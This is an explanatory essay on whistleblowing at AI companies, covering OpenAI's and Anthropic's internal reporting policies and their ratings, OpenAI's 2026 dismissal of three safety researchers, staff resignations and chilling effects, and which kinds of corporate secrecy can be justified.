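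Which of the two routes applies can depend on what someone intended. If a colleague forgot to rerun the test, the tester has a safety concern, but if a manager ordered the colleague not to rerun it, that could be an intentional breach of policy and therefore misconduct. The tester may not know which happened, and OpenAI decides where to send the report.

Even a misconduct investigator reports to a manager "for alignment on outcome and any disciplinary action" rather than deciding the outcome alone. For some types of cases, including retaliation, OpenAI may contact the person who reported 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes. A check at that point would catch a quick dismissal but could miss retaliation that comes later, such as a bad annual review or a lost promotion.

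#### Taking the concern outside

OpenAI promises to protect reports to outside authorities, including regulators, the police and Congress. Its policy links to the California attorney general's hotline for reports of potentially catastrophic safety issues. The list of authorities does not include private safety organisations, and unauthorised disclosure to third parties counts as misconduct.

OpenAI could therefore give the tester's concern only an informal review, then formally investigate the tester for describing the crash to an outside safety group. To defend the distinction between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets, OpenAI cites its technology's implications for US national security. That is a strong reason to protect the details of a cyberattack test, but a weaker reason to hide that nobody completed it.

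After OpenAI dismissed three researchers in the autumn, Karl Koch and two co-authors argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that the company had policed its safety staff more strictly than its own behaviour. Koch founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), the main outside group that examines companies' internal reporting policies.

### Anthropic's policy on breaches of its safety framework

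Anthropic published its policy in December 2025. A month earlier, the Future of Life Institute (2025) had recorded the company saying in a survey that it expected to share more "in the near future". According to AIWI, Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish such a policy without pressure from regulators or a scandal.

Anthropic's policy is much narrower than OpenAI's and covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic says other policies, which it had not published, cover lawbreaking and other misconduct. It also says staff have an emergency system for reporting potentially harmful uses of Claude and a forum for suggesting safety improvements.

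An Anthropic employee can report a breach anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting service. The report goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was Jared Kaplan in December 2025. The officer knows the policy well and has the power to act, but also approves launches, so a complaint about a launch could go to the person who approved it. Complaints about the officer's own behaviour go to Anthropic's president, who is also an executive.

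#### What changed after December

Anthropic revised its reporting policy in February 2026, and the Future of Life Institute scored a version from March 24. That version's title still refers only to the Responsible Scaling Policy. The Responsible Scaling Policy itself changed more, because version 3.0 dropped the firm promise on safeguards.

In December, an employee could have reported a breach of that promise. Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are not commitments, so if the company now falls short of one, there may be no breach to report. An employee could still report other failures, such as a late risk report or an undisclosed redaction. A breach of the separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which California can enforce, seems to fall under the unpublished policies. An employee therefore has to work out which document the company violated before knowing which procedure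 applies.

The later version also lacks several ordinary features of a whistleblowing policy. The institute gave it zero for each of these:

- acknowledging a report within seven days
- telling the reporter about progress within three months
- allowing an appeal
- checking for retaliation during the year after an investigation
- giving staff a separate channel, such as a board committee, for complaints about senior executives
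- protecting responsible disclosure to the media when other channels fail

A score of zero may just mean that the institute found no information. In November, before Anthropic had published its policy, the institute gave it 10 out of 10 for protecting media disclosures, probably because of the company's survey answers. Anthropic's unpublished rules may therefore protect more than its public policy does, but an employee who relied on a survey answer would be taking a risk.

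### What OpenAI's revision left unresolved

OpenAI's 13-page policy from January 2026 replaced a three-page version from October 2024. AIWI had reviewed the old version with whistleblowing experts and sent OpenAI 13 recommendations. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), a preliminary assessment, found that the new text at least partly addressed eight of them, including three of the five that AIWI considered critical. OpenAI gave the Compliance team a central role, created a separate category for AI safety concerns and set deadlines. OpenAI told AIWI that it began the revision before receiving the recommendations, so it is unclear how much they influenced the new policy.

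AIWI called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive at any leading AI company. It also praised OpenAI for apparently letting all staff use the anonymous line to report catastrophic risks, even though California's SB 53 requires such a channel only for certain employees. But the policy did not mention some of the law's other requirements, such as monthly updates during an investigation, so staff cannot tell from it whether OpenAI follows them.

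The remaining gaps affect whether an employee can trust the process:

- **Independence.** OpenAI does not explain how far Compliance is independent of its lawyers, human resources staff and executives. This matters most when the complaint is about an executive.
- **Appeals.** An employee who thinks Compliance reached the wrong conclusion has no stated way to ask someone else to look again, or to take the matter directly to the board's safety committee.
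- **Enforceability.** American technology companies usually employ people "at will", which means they can dismiss them for almost any lawful reason. Unless a policy clearly creates legal rights, a court may not enforce its promise against retaliation. An employee would then have only the protection that the law already gives.

AI companies have been warier of legally enforceable whistleblower protections. The Information reported in January 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had lobbied against laws containing such protections, on the grounds that they could expose trade secrets. But Anthropic openly supported SB 53, which includes some whistleblower protections.

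#### Whether internal reporting is safe

AIWI advises anyone with a serious concern to see an independent lawyer before using an internal channel. It cites research finding that over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involve people who reported internally. The National Whistleblower Center, an American nonprofit, advises against internal channels in general, especially those run by company lawyers, whose duty is to the company.

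The 90% figure is less alarming than it sounds. Most whistleblowers start inside the company. According to AIWI, about three-quarters of the people who received SEC awards in 2021 had done so. We would therefore expect people who reported internally to make up most retaliation cases even if internal reporting carried no extra risk. A company also can't easily punish someone for a confidential report to a regulator if it doesn't know about the report. To compare the risks, we would need to know how many people reported each way and suffered no harm.

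Some evidence suggests that AI staff distrust the channels. AIWI's *AI Companies*, the page for its campaign on whistleblowing policies, reports that many current and former insiders interviewed did not know about or understand their company's system. One respondent to an anonymous survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal for making an official report. The campaign may attract people who are already worried, so these answers show that the fear exists but not how common it is.

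### How the policies score

The Future of Life Institute rates whistleblowing policies on 29 points, drawn from international standards and EU law, with some additions for AI. Its November 2025 scores came before Anthropic published its policy and OpenAI revised its own. The July 2026 edition uses evidence up to June 3.

| Company | November 2025 (out of 10) | July 2026 (out of 10) | Main evidence for the July score |
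|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 | Published policy on breaches of its safety framework |
| Google DeepMind | 4.9 | 5.6 | Survey answers |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 | Published policy |
| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 | Published harassment policy and survey answers |
| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 | Survey answers from 2025 |

The order of the top three means little, because the overall score is an average of five areas. Anthropic leads because it got full marks for provisions specific to AI, where OpenAI got 6. But OpenAI scored 6 on how companies investigate reports, and Anthropic scored 3, so an employee who mainly wants a prompt answer would probably prefer OpenAI's policy.

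One of OpenAI's scores also looks wrong. In July, the institute gave it zero on whether investigators can communicate with anonymous reporters, although OpenAI's policy describes such communication and the institute had given it 10 in November. With a 10, OpenAI's total would rise to about 5.6, almost level with Anthropic's.

Google's score shows the limits of rating what companies say. Google received 9 out of 10 for stating that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements cannot block safety-related whistleblowing. Four months later, the public learned of the lifetime ban on criticism in some DeepMind contracts. The ban does not necessarily contradict Google's statement, because it concerned public criticism, but a job applicant who saw only the score would not have known about it.

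The institute said that Meta's enforcement of its agreement with Sarah Wynn-Williams undermined the company's reasonable marks for policy. Meta was still developing a procedure for reporting catastrophic risks and breaches of its AI framework. Reports would go to executives including the chief AI officer.

### The campaign to publish policies and results

AIWI launched its Publish Your Policies campaign in July 2025, with support from more than 35 signatories. AIWI asks companies for two levels of transparency. At Level 1, a company publishes its internal reporting policy, so outsiders can see who may report, what they may report and what should happen next. At Level 2, it also publishes evidence of how the system works in practice, such as the number of reports, their outcomes, complaints of retaliation and the satisfaction of people who made reports.

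| Company | Level 1: policy | Level 2: results |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | Partly, for breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy | No |
| Google DeepMind | No, only general rules in Google's code of conduct | No |
| Meta | No, only related documents | No |
| xAI | No | No |
| Mistral | No | No |

The table shows the position in early June 2026. Anthropic's place is debatable because AIWI counted it among the companies that had published a policy in December 2025, but only OpenAI has a "yes" in the campaign's own table. The first level is also less demanding in practice than on paper. AIWI lists an appeals process and a clear statement that the policy creates enforceable rights for that level, but OpenAI's policy has neither.

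Companies have little reason to keep their reporting policies secret. As AIWI points out, a description of who receives a complaint and when they must reply contains no trade secrets. Publishing the policy can also help the company, because employees who know about an internal channel may use it before contacting a journalist.

Results are more sensitive and harder to interpret. Suppose a company with 2,000 staff announces that it received four safety reports in a year, all anonymous, and upheld none. Perhaps little went wrong, or perhaps most people were too frightened to report and the investigators dismissed the few who did. An anonymous staff survey about trust in the system would help readers judge which explanation is more likely. With so few reports, the company would also have to keep its descriptions vague to avoid identifying anyone.

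A high number of internal reports does not necessarily reflect badly on a company. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more reports tended to face fewer and smaller government fines, and fewer serious lawsuits. This may be because reporting helps companies fix problems early, or because well-run companies both encourage reports and break fewer laws.

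AIWI cites a 2024 study which found that 54% of 70 Dutch companies published statistics on whistleblowing cases. The Future of Life Institute names Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens among large companies that are very open about their whistleblowing systems. But the institute gave all nine AI developers in its July index zero for measuring how well their whistleblowing systems work.

Anthropic may be the closest to regularly disclosing how its reporting channel is used. It has committed to monitoring compliance with its reporting policy, including through outside reviews, and it once informally shared some information about the channel's use during a review with METR. It has not promised to publish this information regularly.

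One AI company responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. Koch disclosed the letter in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, but would not name the company because AIWI was still trying to work with it privately. He said AIWI had offered the company help before and after the launch, and that AIWI was comfortable with its own legal position. The Information also reported the letter without naming the company. The public therefore cannot ask the company for its side, or judge whether it objected to the request for its policy or to the way AIWI had approached its staff. Alphabet and Meta did not reply when Transformer asked whether they would publish their policies, but that is no evidence that either sent the letter.

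## What has happened to people who raised concerns?

Some people who raised concerns at AI companies lost their jobs, and others resigned and then publicly criticised their employers. The companies deny that they dismissed anyone for speaking up. The hardest case to judge is OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026, because by the end of October OpenAI had not said publicly what information they had mishandled or which rule they had broken.

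### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The article's first version named nobody, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports* (2026). A later version, citing anonymous sources, named Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The three say they did not tell the press themselves.

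Korbak and Balesni studied whether people can still monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Both also worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, one of the two organisations OpenAI had asked to examine it. Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use. Before joining OpenAI, Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Wang had led a team at the British government's AI institute, and Balesni had helped to found Apollo Research. Their backgrounds helped them work with outsiders, but also gave them contacts that an employer worried about leaks would notice.

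#### OpenAI's account

OpenAI first said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On October 9 it added that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies, and called the violations a "significant breach of trust". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that a spokesperson described a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group. OpenAI also gave TechCrunch an internal memo in which a research leader praised the researchers' work and told staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

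The company has good reasons to be strict about such information, since safety researchers often see details of unreleased models that competitors would like to have. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking model designs to an outside expert, and that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. OpenAI's public statements do not connect the three with the alleged bugging, but the arrest may help explain why the company was nervous about its secrets.

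#### The researchers' account

Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied on October 8 with a four-page letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied that they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They explained each person's conduct separately, and the explanations concern quite different events.

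| Researcher | What the researcher says happened | Why the researcher says OpenAI acted |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He communicated closely with METR during the Hugging Face investigation, while OpenAI was still working out its rules for it | OpenAI told him, verbally, that it was the way he communicated with METR |
| Balesni | He worked with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, with the support of senior people at OpenAI, and removed sensitive details before sharing material | He believes the three put safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term corporate interests |
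| Wang | She had access to an executive's email for recruiting, asked the IT department to remove it, later opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes | OpenAI told her it was because she had accessed the executive's email |

They also denied leaking information for The Information's September 1 article, *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*. It described a technique that improved the Astra model's performance but left less of the model's thinking visible. The researchers said the article had undermined their own attempts to get companies to agree on limits for such designs. If so, they had a reason not to leak the information, though an outsider can't check how much the article damaged those talks.

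#### What the two sides dispute

Nobody disputes that OpenAI dismissed the three, that its stated reason was the handling of information, or that Korbak's job included talking to METR. The two sides also agree on much of what should happen next. In the memo, OpenAI endorsed the researchers' requests to bring in outside safety auditors, keep models monitorable and let its safety staff talk openly with the rest of the field.

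OpenAI says the policies were clear, while Korbak and colleagues say that policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time". Both could be partly right, because a company can have a clear general ban on sharing confidential material without having settled what its contact person may send to METR during an emergency.

They also disagree about whether anything confidential left the company. Balesni says he removed the sensitive details first, but people can sincerely disagree about what is sensitive. A safety researcher may mainly want to discuss the fact that a future model's reasoning will be harder to read, while an executive may worry that a competitor could work out from that fact which technique OpenAI is using.

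The researchers' suspicion about OpenAI's motive rests partly on timing. All three had posted on X in September to raise safety concerns or call for slower development, according to CNBC, as cited by Bot Mutiny. But by the researchers' own count, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, and there is no sign that OpenAI dismissed people simply for signing it. OpenAI could still have dismissed a few critics to deter others. If it would normally give a warning to an engineer who opened an executive's email by accident, dismissing Wang for the same thing would suggest another motive. OpenAI has published nothing that shows how it treats similar mistakes by staff who have never criticised it.

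OpenAI's explanation to the press also differs from Korbak's account of what it told him in private. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to communication with METR or to the Hugging Face incident. Korbak says the head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. The two accounts could both be true, because "the way" he communicated could mean an unapproved channel or an overly detailed message rather than the contact itself. Korbak says he did not get a written explanation, which would have settled this.

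#### What OpenAI has not disclosed

OpenAI did not directly answer TechCrunch's questions about which policies the three had broken or how it protects employees who raise safety concerns. It also did not say what information was involved. According to Nolan, Bloomberg reported that at least some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. This differs slightly from the later reports about model designs.

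Korbak and colleagues also mention a rumour that they had shared a board-level memo, and say OpenAI never raised it with them. Outsiders cannot tell whether the rumour was part of the case or only office gossip, which OpenAI would have had no reason to raise. If it was part of the case, OpenAI should have asked them about it, because its own policy provides for interviews in misconduct cases.

OpenAI may have good reasons for saying little. It might face a lawsuit, and a full account could reveal the information it wants to protect, or details the three would rather keep private. But it could name the rule without describing the information, and that would be enough for other employees to know what to avoid.

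#### Later developments

More details emerged later in October. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. Signal is an encrypted messaging app that can delete messages automatically.

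This is weak evidence of a leak. Many people who work on sensitive subjects use disappearing messages, and Redwood was the other organisation that OpenAI had invited to examine the Hugging Face breach. But an employer could reasonably object to staff discussing company business in messages that leave no record. The deletion also hurt the researchers, because the full conversations might have shown that they had shared nothing confidential.

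On October 29, Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats asked OpenAI to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. They sent 11 sets of questions, with answers due by November 13. They wanted to know what information the three dismissed people had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups.

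The lawmakers called the three "apparent whistleblowers", but the researchers said in their letter that they had talked to outside experts as part of their work, and did not claim to have exposed wrongdoing. The difference matters legally because California's whistleblower laws do not protect disclosures to a safety group. OpenAI can also say truthfully in its defence that it protects people who raise concerns, and still dismiss someone over an ordinary working conversation.

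The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify cutting back its work with METR and other auditors. So far, that does not seem to have happened. The embedded assessors that OpenAI announced in November include Balesni's former employer, Apollo Research. It is less clear how freely employees will speak to the assessors after seeing what happened to METR's previous contact.

### Earlier disputes at Google and OpenAI

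Companies had accused safety and ethics researchers of breaking internal rules before, and the researchers had disputed the accusations. In December 2020, Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, left after a disagreement over a paper about the risks of large language models. Google had told her to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. She set conditions for agreeing and said that if Google did not meet them, she would arrange a date to leave. Google treated this as an immediate resignation, while Gebru said the company had fired her. Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, said the paper ignored too much relevant work.

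Outsiders could judge at least that last claim, because the paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, came out in March 2021. Nobody outside OpenAI can examine whatever Balesni or Korbak shared. In February 2021, Google also dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who had led the team with Gebru, and accused her of moving confidential documents out of the company. Mitchell had been searching her emails for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

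Leopold Aschenbrenner's case is much closer to the 2026 dismissals. OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. That June, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the supposed leak was a brainstorming document on safety and security. He said he had removed anything sensitive before sending it to three outside researchers for feedback, and that OpenAI had objected to a line about planning for highly capable AI by 2027 or 2028. He had also given board members a memo criticising the company's security, and he said OpenAI told him this was partly why it dismissed him. OpenAI said the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

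Korbak and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have punished conduct it considered normal only a month earlier. Yet OpenAI had already dismissed Aschenbrenner in 2024 for sharing a document he thought he had made safe to share, so its safety staff had some warning that their own judgement might not protect them. But Aschenbrenner had sought feedback on his own initiative, while OpenAI had assigned Korbak to deal with METR. It is also odd that two and a half years after the first dispute, OpenAI's researchers could still say they did not know what they were allowed to share.

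### What people revealed when they resigned

People who resign can criticise a company before it acts against them. But public debate often fails to distinguish criticism of AI in general from evidence about a company's conduct.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to *AISN #81*, a September 2026 newsletter from the Center for AI Safety. The resignation drew a surge of public attention to these risks. However, the warning is limited evidence of how the companies operate. The danger of extinction is a forecast about the technology, shared by many people who have never worked at an AI company. The claim that the companies are irresponsible is a judgement, and readers would need to know what Coxon saw at Anthropic to assess it. Coxon's view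 of OpenAI is weaker evidence still, because Coxon's inside knowledge was of Anthropic.

Not everyone at Anthropic rejects the forecast. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he judged current models to be low-risk. People can therefore agree that AI is extremely dangerous but disagree about whether Anthropic is behaving well. Anthropic's standing answer to the charge of irresponsibility, which it gave when it revised its safety policy, is that if careful developers stop, the least careful ones set the pace.

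David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, an October 2026 article in Digital Market Reports, quotes him calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. It had just shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over its safety results, which gives some support to the claim about slowing down.

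Robinson's criticism is more informative than it would be from most employees, because someone who oversees safety reports can compare what the testers found with what the company published. But "broken" could mean that executives removed bad results from a report, or that exhausted staff had three days to write one. A sentence such as "we learned of a failed cyberattack test and left it out" would be much more useful to the public, but a confidentiality agreement would probably forbid it.

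Two other OpenAI employees made this more useful kind of claim without resigning. Months before the Hugging Face breach, they warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. The New York Times reported the exchange, and the House Democrats cited it in their letter, as Constantin describes. The Democrats also complained that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar on August 31.

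This claim concerns a particular practice at a particular time, so investigators can test it by asking for the messages and monitoring logs. OpenAI later published a result that fits the warning. On October 29 it said that when it replayed the breach through its new monitors, they raised an alarm more than 30 hours ahead. That suggests better monitoring could have helped, though it is easier to detect a breach that has already happened than one nobody has imagined. The episode also shows that an employee can raise a concern only inside the company, in line with its policy, without changing anything.

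### Have the dismissals silenced other staff?

A chilling effect occurs when fear of punishment stops people who have done nothing wrong from doing something legitimate. Korbak et al. say the dismissals had this effect on their former colleagues, who had become afraid to speak. On X, Wang told everyone still at OpenAI that "you could be next".

When a company punishes someone without saying which rule they broke, the safest response for everyone else is to avoid anything that resembles what that person did. A researcher might stop asking METR for advice, even where OpenAI would have approved. The report that investigators looked at personal phones could make people even more careful. This could happen even if OpenAI acted in good faith, because a justified dismissal can frighten employees who did nothing wrong if nobody explains it.

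But the evidence that it has happened is thin. The three researchers have a stake in the claim and were no longer at OpenAI to observe it. No survey of the company's staff from before and after the dismissals appears to be public. The other evidence is older or comes from other companies. AIWI's interviews and survey, for example, found some distrust of companies' reporting channels. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking companies not to retaliate against critics. Six of them signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

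Research on other industries suggests that such fears are reasonable. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied frauds at large American companies. In 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, that person said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. An engineer who questions a test threshold in a meeting runs a much smaller risk than these employees, who had exposed fraud.

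#### Why counting critics does not work

Hundreds of OpenAI employees signed a petition on the pace of AI development, and unnamed employees have kept talking to reporters. Staff could still be afraid to speak, since the number of public critics depends on how many people are worried as well as on what share of them dare to speak.

The number of public critics at a company can rise even as worried people there become less likely to speak. Suppose 20 people at a company have a serious safety concern, and 10 of them go public. A year later the models are more dangerous, so 100 people are worried, and 20 go public. The company looks more open because it has twice as many critics, but the share of worried people who speak has fallen from 50% to 20%, and the number who keep quiet has risen from 10 to 80. Similarly, a company that fixes its problems may have fewer critics and look less open, even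 if people with concerns are no less willing to speak.

An anonymous survey would be better, but frightened employees may not believe that it is anonymous. Randomised response, a method researchers have had since the 1960s, partly solves this problem. Each employee privately flips a coin before answering the question "Have you kept a safety concern to yourself because you feared the consequences?" Those who get heads answer "yes" regardless, and those who get tails tell the truth. If 60 out of 100 people answer "yes", about 50 of those answers come from the coin. The other 10 come from the roughly 50 people who answered truthfully, so about 20% of staff have kept quiet out of fear. No manager could tell whether a particular person's "yes" came from the coin. The estimate is rough in a small team, and somebody the staff trust would need to run the survey, but an AI company could do this at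 little cost.

### Why an insider may be wrong

Insiders usually know more than outsiders about what they saw, but they may know little about the rest of the company. At the invented company, nobody reran the crashed cyberattack test. A tester at another company could easily believe the same about a test there and be honestly mistaken, because a colleague had repeated it the next morning without telling them.

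The letter from the three researchers defends all of them, so each signer partly vouches for events that the others know better. Wang, for example, can describe what happened with the executive's email, but she may not know everything that Korbak told METR. None of the three has seen all the evidence that OpenAI's investigators collected.

People who leave also have reasons to slant their accounts. Someone who lost a job may want to protect their reputation, and someone who resigned may want to justify giving up a large salary. Memory can also distort what they report. After the Hugging Face breach, an employee who once had mild doubts about monitoring may remember giving a clear warning. An email written before the breach is much better evidence than a later recollection.

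The same caution applies to OpenAI, which has a reputation to protect and controls most of the records. When it says it does not dismiss people for raising concerns, it is describing its own motives, which are in question. Claims are more credible when a second person confirms them independently, when they go against the speaker's interests, or when they name a date and a document someone could ask for. Wang's admission that she opened the email is credible partly because it goes against her interests.

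### Leaving or staying

Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) on October 8, the same day the three researchers published their letter. Bengio is a pioneer of deep learning, the method behind today's AI models. Although OpenAI had just dismissed them, the researchers instead urged their former colleagues "to keep holding OpenAI to its mission", which assumes that at least some of them stay.

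One argument for safety staff leaving a company they distrust is that staying helps it. Their work makes its models more reliable and easier to sell, and their presence reassures customers and regulators. If executives regularly overrule them, the company gains that reassurance without becoming safer. People who leave can also criticise the company more freely, though confidentiality agreements may limit the details they can share. Coxon's resignation showed how much attention one departure can attract. Sofia Liguori tried raising her objections inside Google DeepMind before she took them to the press.

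Employees who stay keep their access to the evidence. At Anthropic, staff who have read a full risk report can object to its redactions, but that check does little if the most sceptical of them have left. In California, current employees also have clearer legal protection than people who first report a problem after leaving. Finally, companies need people to run tests like those that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

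If many of the most worried people resign, the remaining safety team will be less worried on average and may approve launches that the old team would have opposed. The company could hire equally careful replacements, but they would need time to learn its systems, and careful people may be the least willing to apply after a public quarrel.

A researcher who can delay a launch gives up more by leaving than someone whose warnings are ignored. But even an ignored warning can become valuable later. The House Democrats could question OpenAI about its monitoring because two employees had been in a position to notice the problem and tell executives.

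Some people who leave an AI company can still learn what happens inside it. Beth Barnes went from OpenAI to METR, and Balesni went the other way, from Apollo Research to OpenAI. But outside reviewers may depend on an employee like Korbak to explain what the company shows them.

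## How much secrecy can a company justify?

An AI company can justify keeping many technical details from the public, though often only for a limited time. Keeping the same details from a regulator is much harder to justify, and so is hiding the bare fact that the company broke one of its own rules.

Suppose the invented company hires a contractor for six weeks to help write up its safety tests. Its safety framework requires it to check, before every launch, whether the model would help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. The contractor looks through a folder for the results and finds that nobody ran this test on the model now on sale. The folder also contains the test questions, notes on how the company trained the model, some customers' conversations and a long email argument between named employees. The company has a good reason to keep each of those documents confidential, but it would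 struggle to justify hiding the fact that it skipped a required test.

### Six reasons for secrecy

| Reason | What it justifies withholding | From whom | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Details of defences; flaws that nobody has fixed | The public, but not officials who can store them safely | Until the company fixes the flaw or replaces the defence |
| Misuse | Prompts, methods and answers that would help someone do harm | Everyone except officials and vetted experts | Possibly for good |
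| Trade secrets | Training methods, data sources, product plans | Competitors, and so the public | As long as they give the company an advantage |
| Help to competitors | Research that would speed up other developers | Other developers, and so the public | Until others find it too, or safeguards catch up |
| Privacy | Customers' conversations; most employees' names | Everyone who does not need them for an investigation | Usually for good |
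| Candour | Drafts, opinions and early doubts | The public | Until the decision, and for some years afterwards |

Secrecy is easiest to defend on security grounds, because nobody can take back a stolen copy of a model's weights. But security justifies less secrecy than companies sometimes suggest. Bommasani and colleagues think companies can publish general details of a risk, and should give advance notice of a specific weakness to those who can fix it. They add that hiding flaws is a poor way to make a system secure.

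Business groups have also applied the security argument to disclosures made to regulators. In a joint letter on California's SB 53, three groups warned that criminals or foreign governments might steal companies' risk summaries from the state. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) reproduced the letter in its September analysis of the bill. An office that collects such summaries from every leading developer would be an attractive target. That risk is a reason to store the summaries securely, or to let officials read the most sensitive files at the company, but it doesn't justify telling officials nothing.

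Dangerous findings can need to stay secret for longer than an ordinary security flaw. If the contractor published prompts that got the model to explain how to grow a virus, people could try them on other companies' models, and the biology would still be correct after every company had blocked the prompts. Even announcing that a model gives such help could attract people who want it, which may justify a short delay while the company adds safeguards. The case for secrecy is weak for anything already in a textbook. SB 53 similarly does not count a risk from information that people can easily find elsewhere in much the same form.

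Trade secret protection encourages investment, because a company has less reason to spend a billion dollars on better training methods if an employee can hand the results to a rival. Yet Bommasani and colleagues point out that a company loses little by publishing what its competitors already know, and that it can give more sensitive material to the government if the government keeps it safe. Trade secrecy can also hurt people who have no interest in competing with the company. Katyal argues that courts too often refuse to let criminal defendants see the source code of software that produced the evidence against them.

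A company may also want to keep information from competitors for public safety rather than commercial advantage. If it publishes a way to double the speed of AI research, even the least careful developer can use it. Anthropic gave this reason for its redactions to METR's November report, though such secrets are usually worth money too. The argument applies much better to discoveries than to failures. Learning about the missing pathogen test would not help rivals build a better model, though it might lead them to skip some tests themselves.

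A company can justify some secrecy to protect the privacy of customers who typed something personal into a chatbot, and of junior staff who could face harassment over a mistake. Bommasani and colleagues say that most of the information the public needs about AI models contains nothing personal, apart from some training data and detailed records of use. A company can usually delete the names and publish the rest. An executive who approved a launch has a weaker claim to anonymity than the engineer who ran the tests.

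Finally, people argue more honestly when they expect their words to stay private. If every email might become public, the engineer who thinks a test is inadequate may not write it down, and the company will make worse decisions. Governments make the same argument. American freedom-of-information law lets federal agencies withhold records of internal deliberation for up to 25 years, but the exemption generally covers opinions and drafts, not facts or final decisions. Under a similar rule, the company could keep the email argument private but not the fact that it launched without the test.

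SB 53 makes some of these reasons legal grounds for redaction. In documents that the law requires it to publish, a developer may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The law does not list protecting candour or avoiding embarrassment as grounds for redaction. The business groups objected to having to justify redactions at all.

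### Can a company justify a ban on criticism?

All six reasons for secrecy depend on information that outsiders lack, so none easily supports a ban on criticism based on public facts. A former employee who calls a published framework reckless tells attackers and rivals nothing new and does not reveal customers' secrets or colleagues' doubts.

The best defence of such bans is that readers infer more from an insider's opinion than the insider actually says. If a former head of testing calls the company reckless, people will assume she saw something alarming, even if she cites only public documents. The company might have records that would clear it but be unable to publish them. A ban on criticism would protect it from an accusation it cannot answer.

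Bans on speaking can also help settle disputes. When someone leaves after a quarrel, both sides may prefer a payment and a mutual promise of silence to years of public argument, and adults are normally free to make that bargain.

If a company cannot publicly answer a critic's accusation, it can let an outside reviewer read the records and report whether they support the critic, which is less drastic than requiring the critic's silence. A settlement that does require silence is easiest to defend if both sides negotiated it, the employee received something new, and the promise has an end date and an exception for safety. OpenAI's old exit agreement, which threatened equity that people had already earned, fell far short of this standard. Even a fair settlement can harm the public, which may lose a warning and receives none of the money.

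### The case for openness

People who distrust a model can stop using it, but Bommasani and colleagues note that individuals cannot meaningfully opt out of AI's effects on society. If the untested model helped someone start an epidemic, many of the victims would never have used it. The company and its investors gain from an early launch, while much of the possible harm would fall on people who had no say in the decision.

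Regulators also depend on insiders. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, but the invented company's system card doesn't show that a test is missing, so an official reading it would not find out unless someone who had seen the folder mentioned it.

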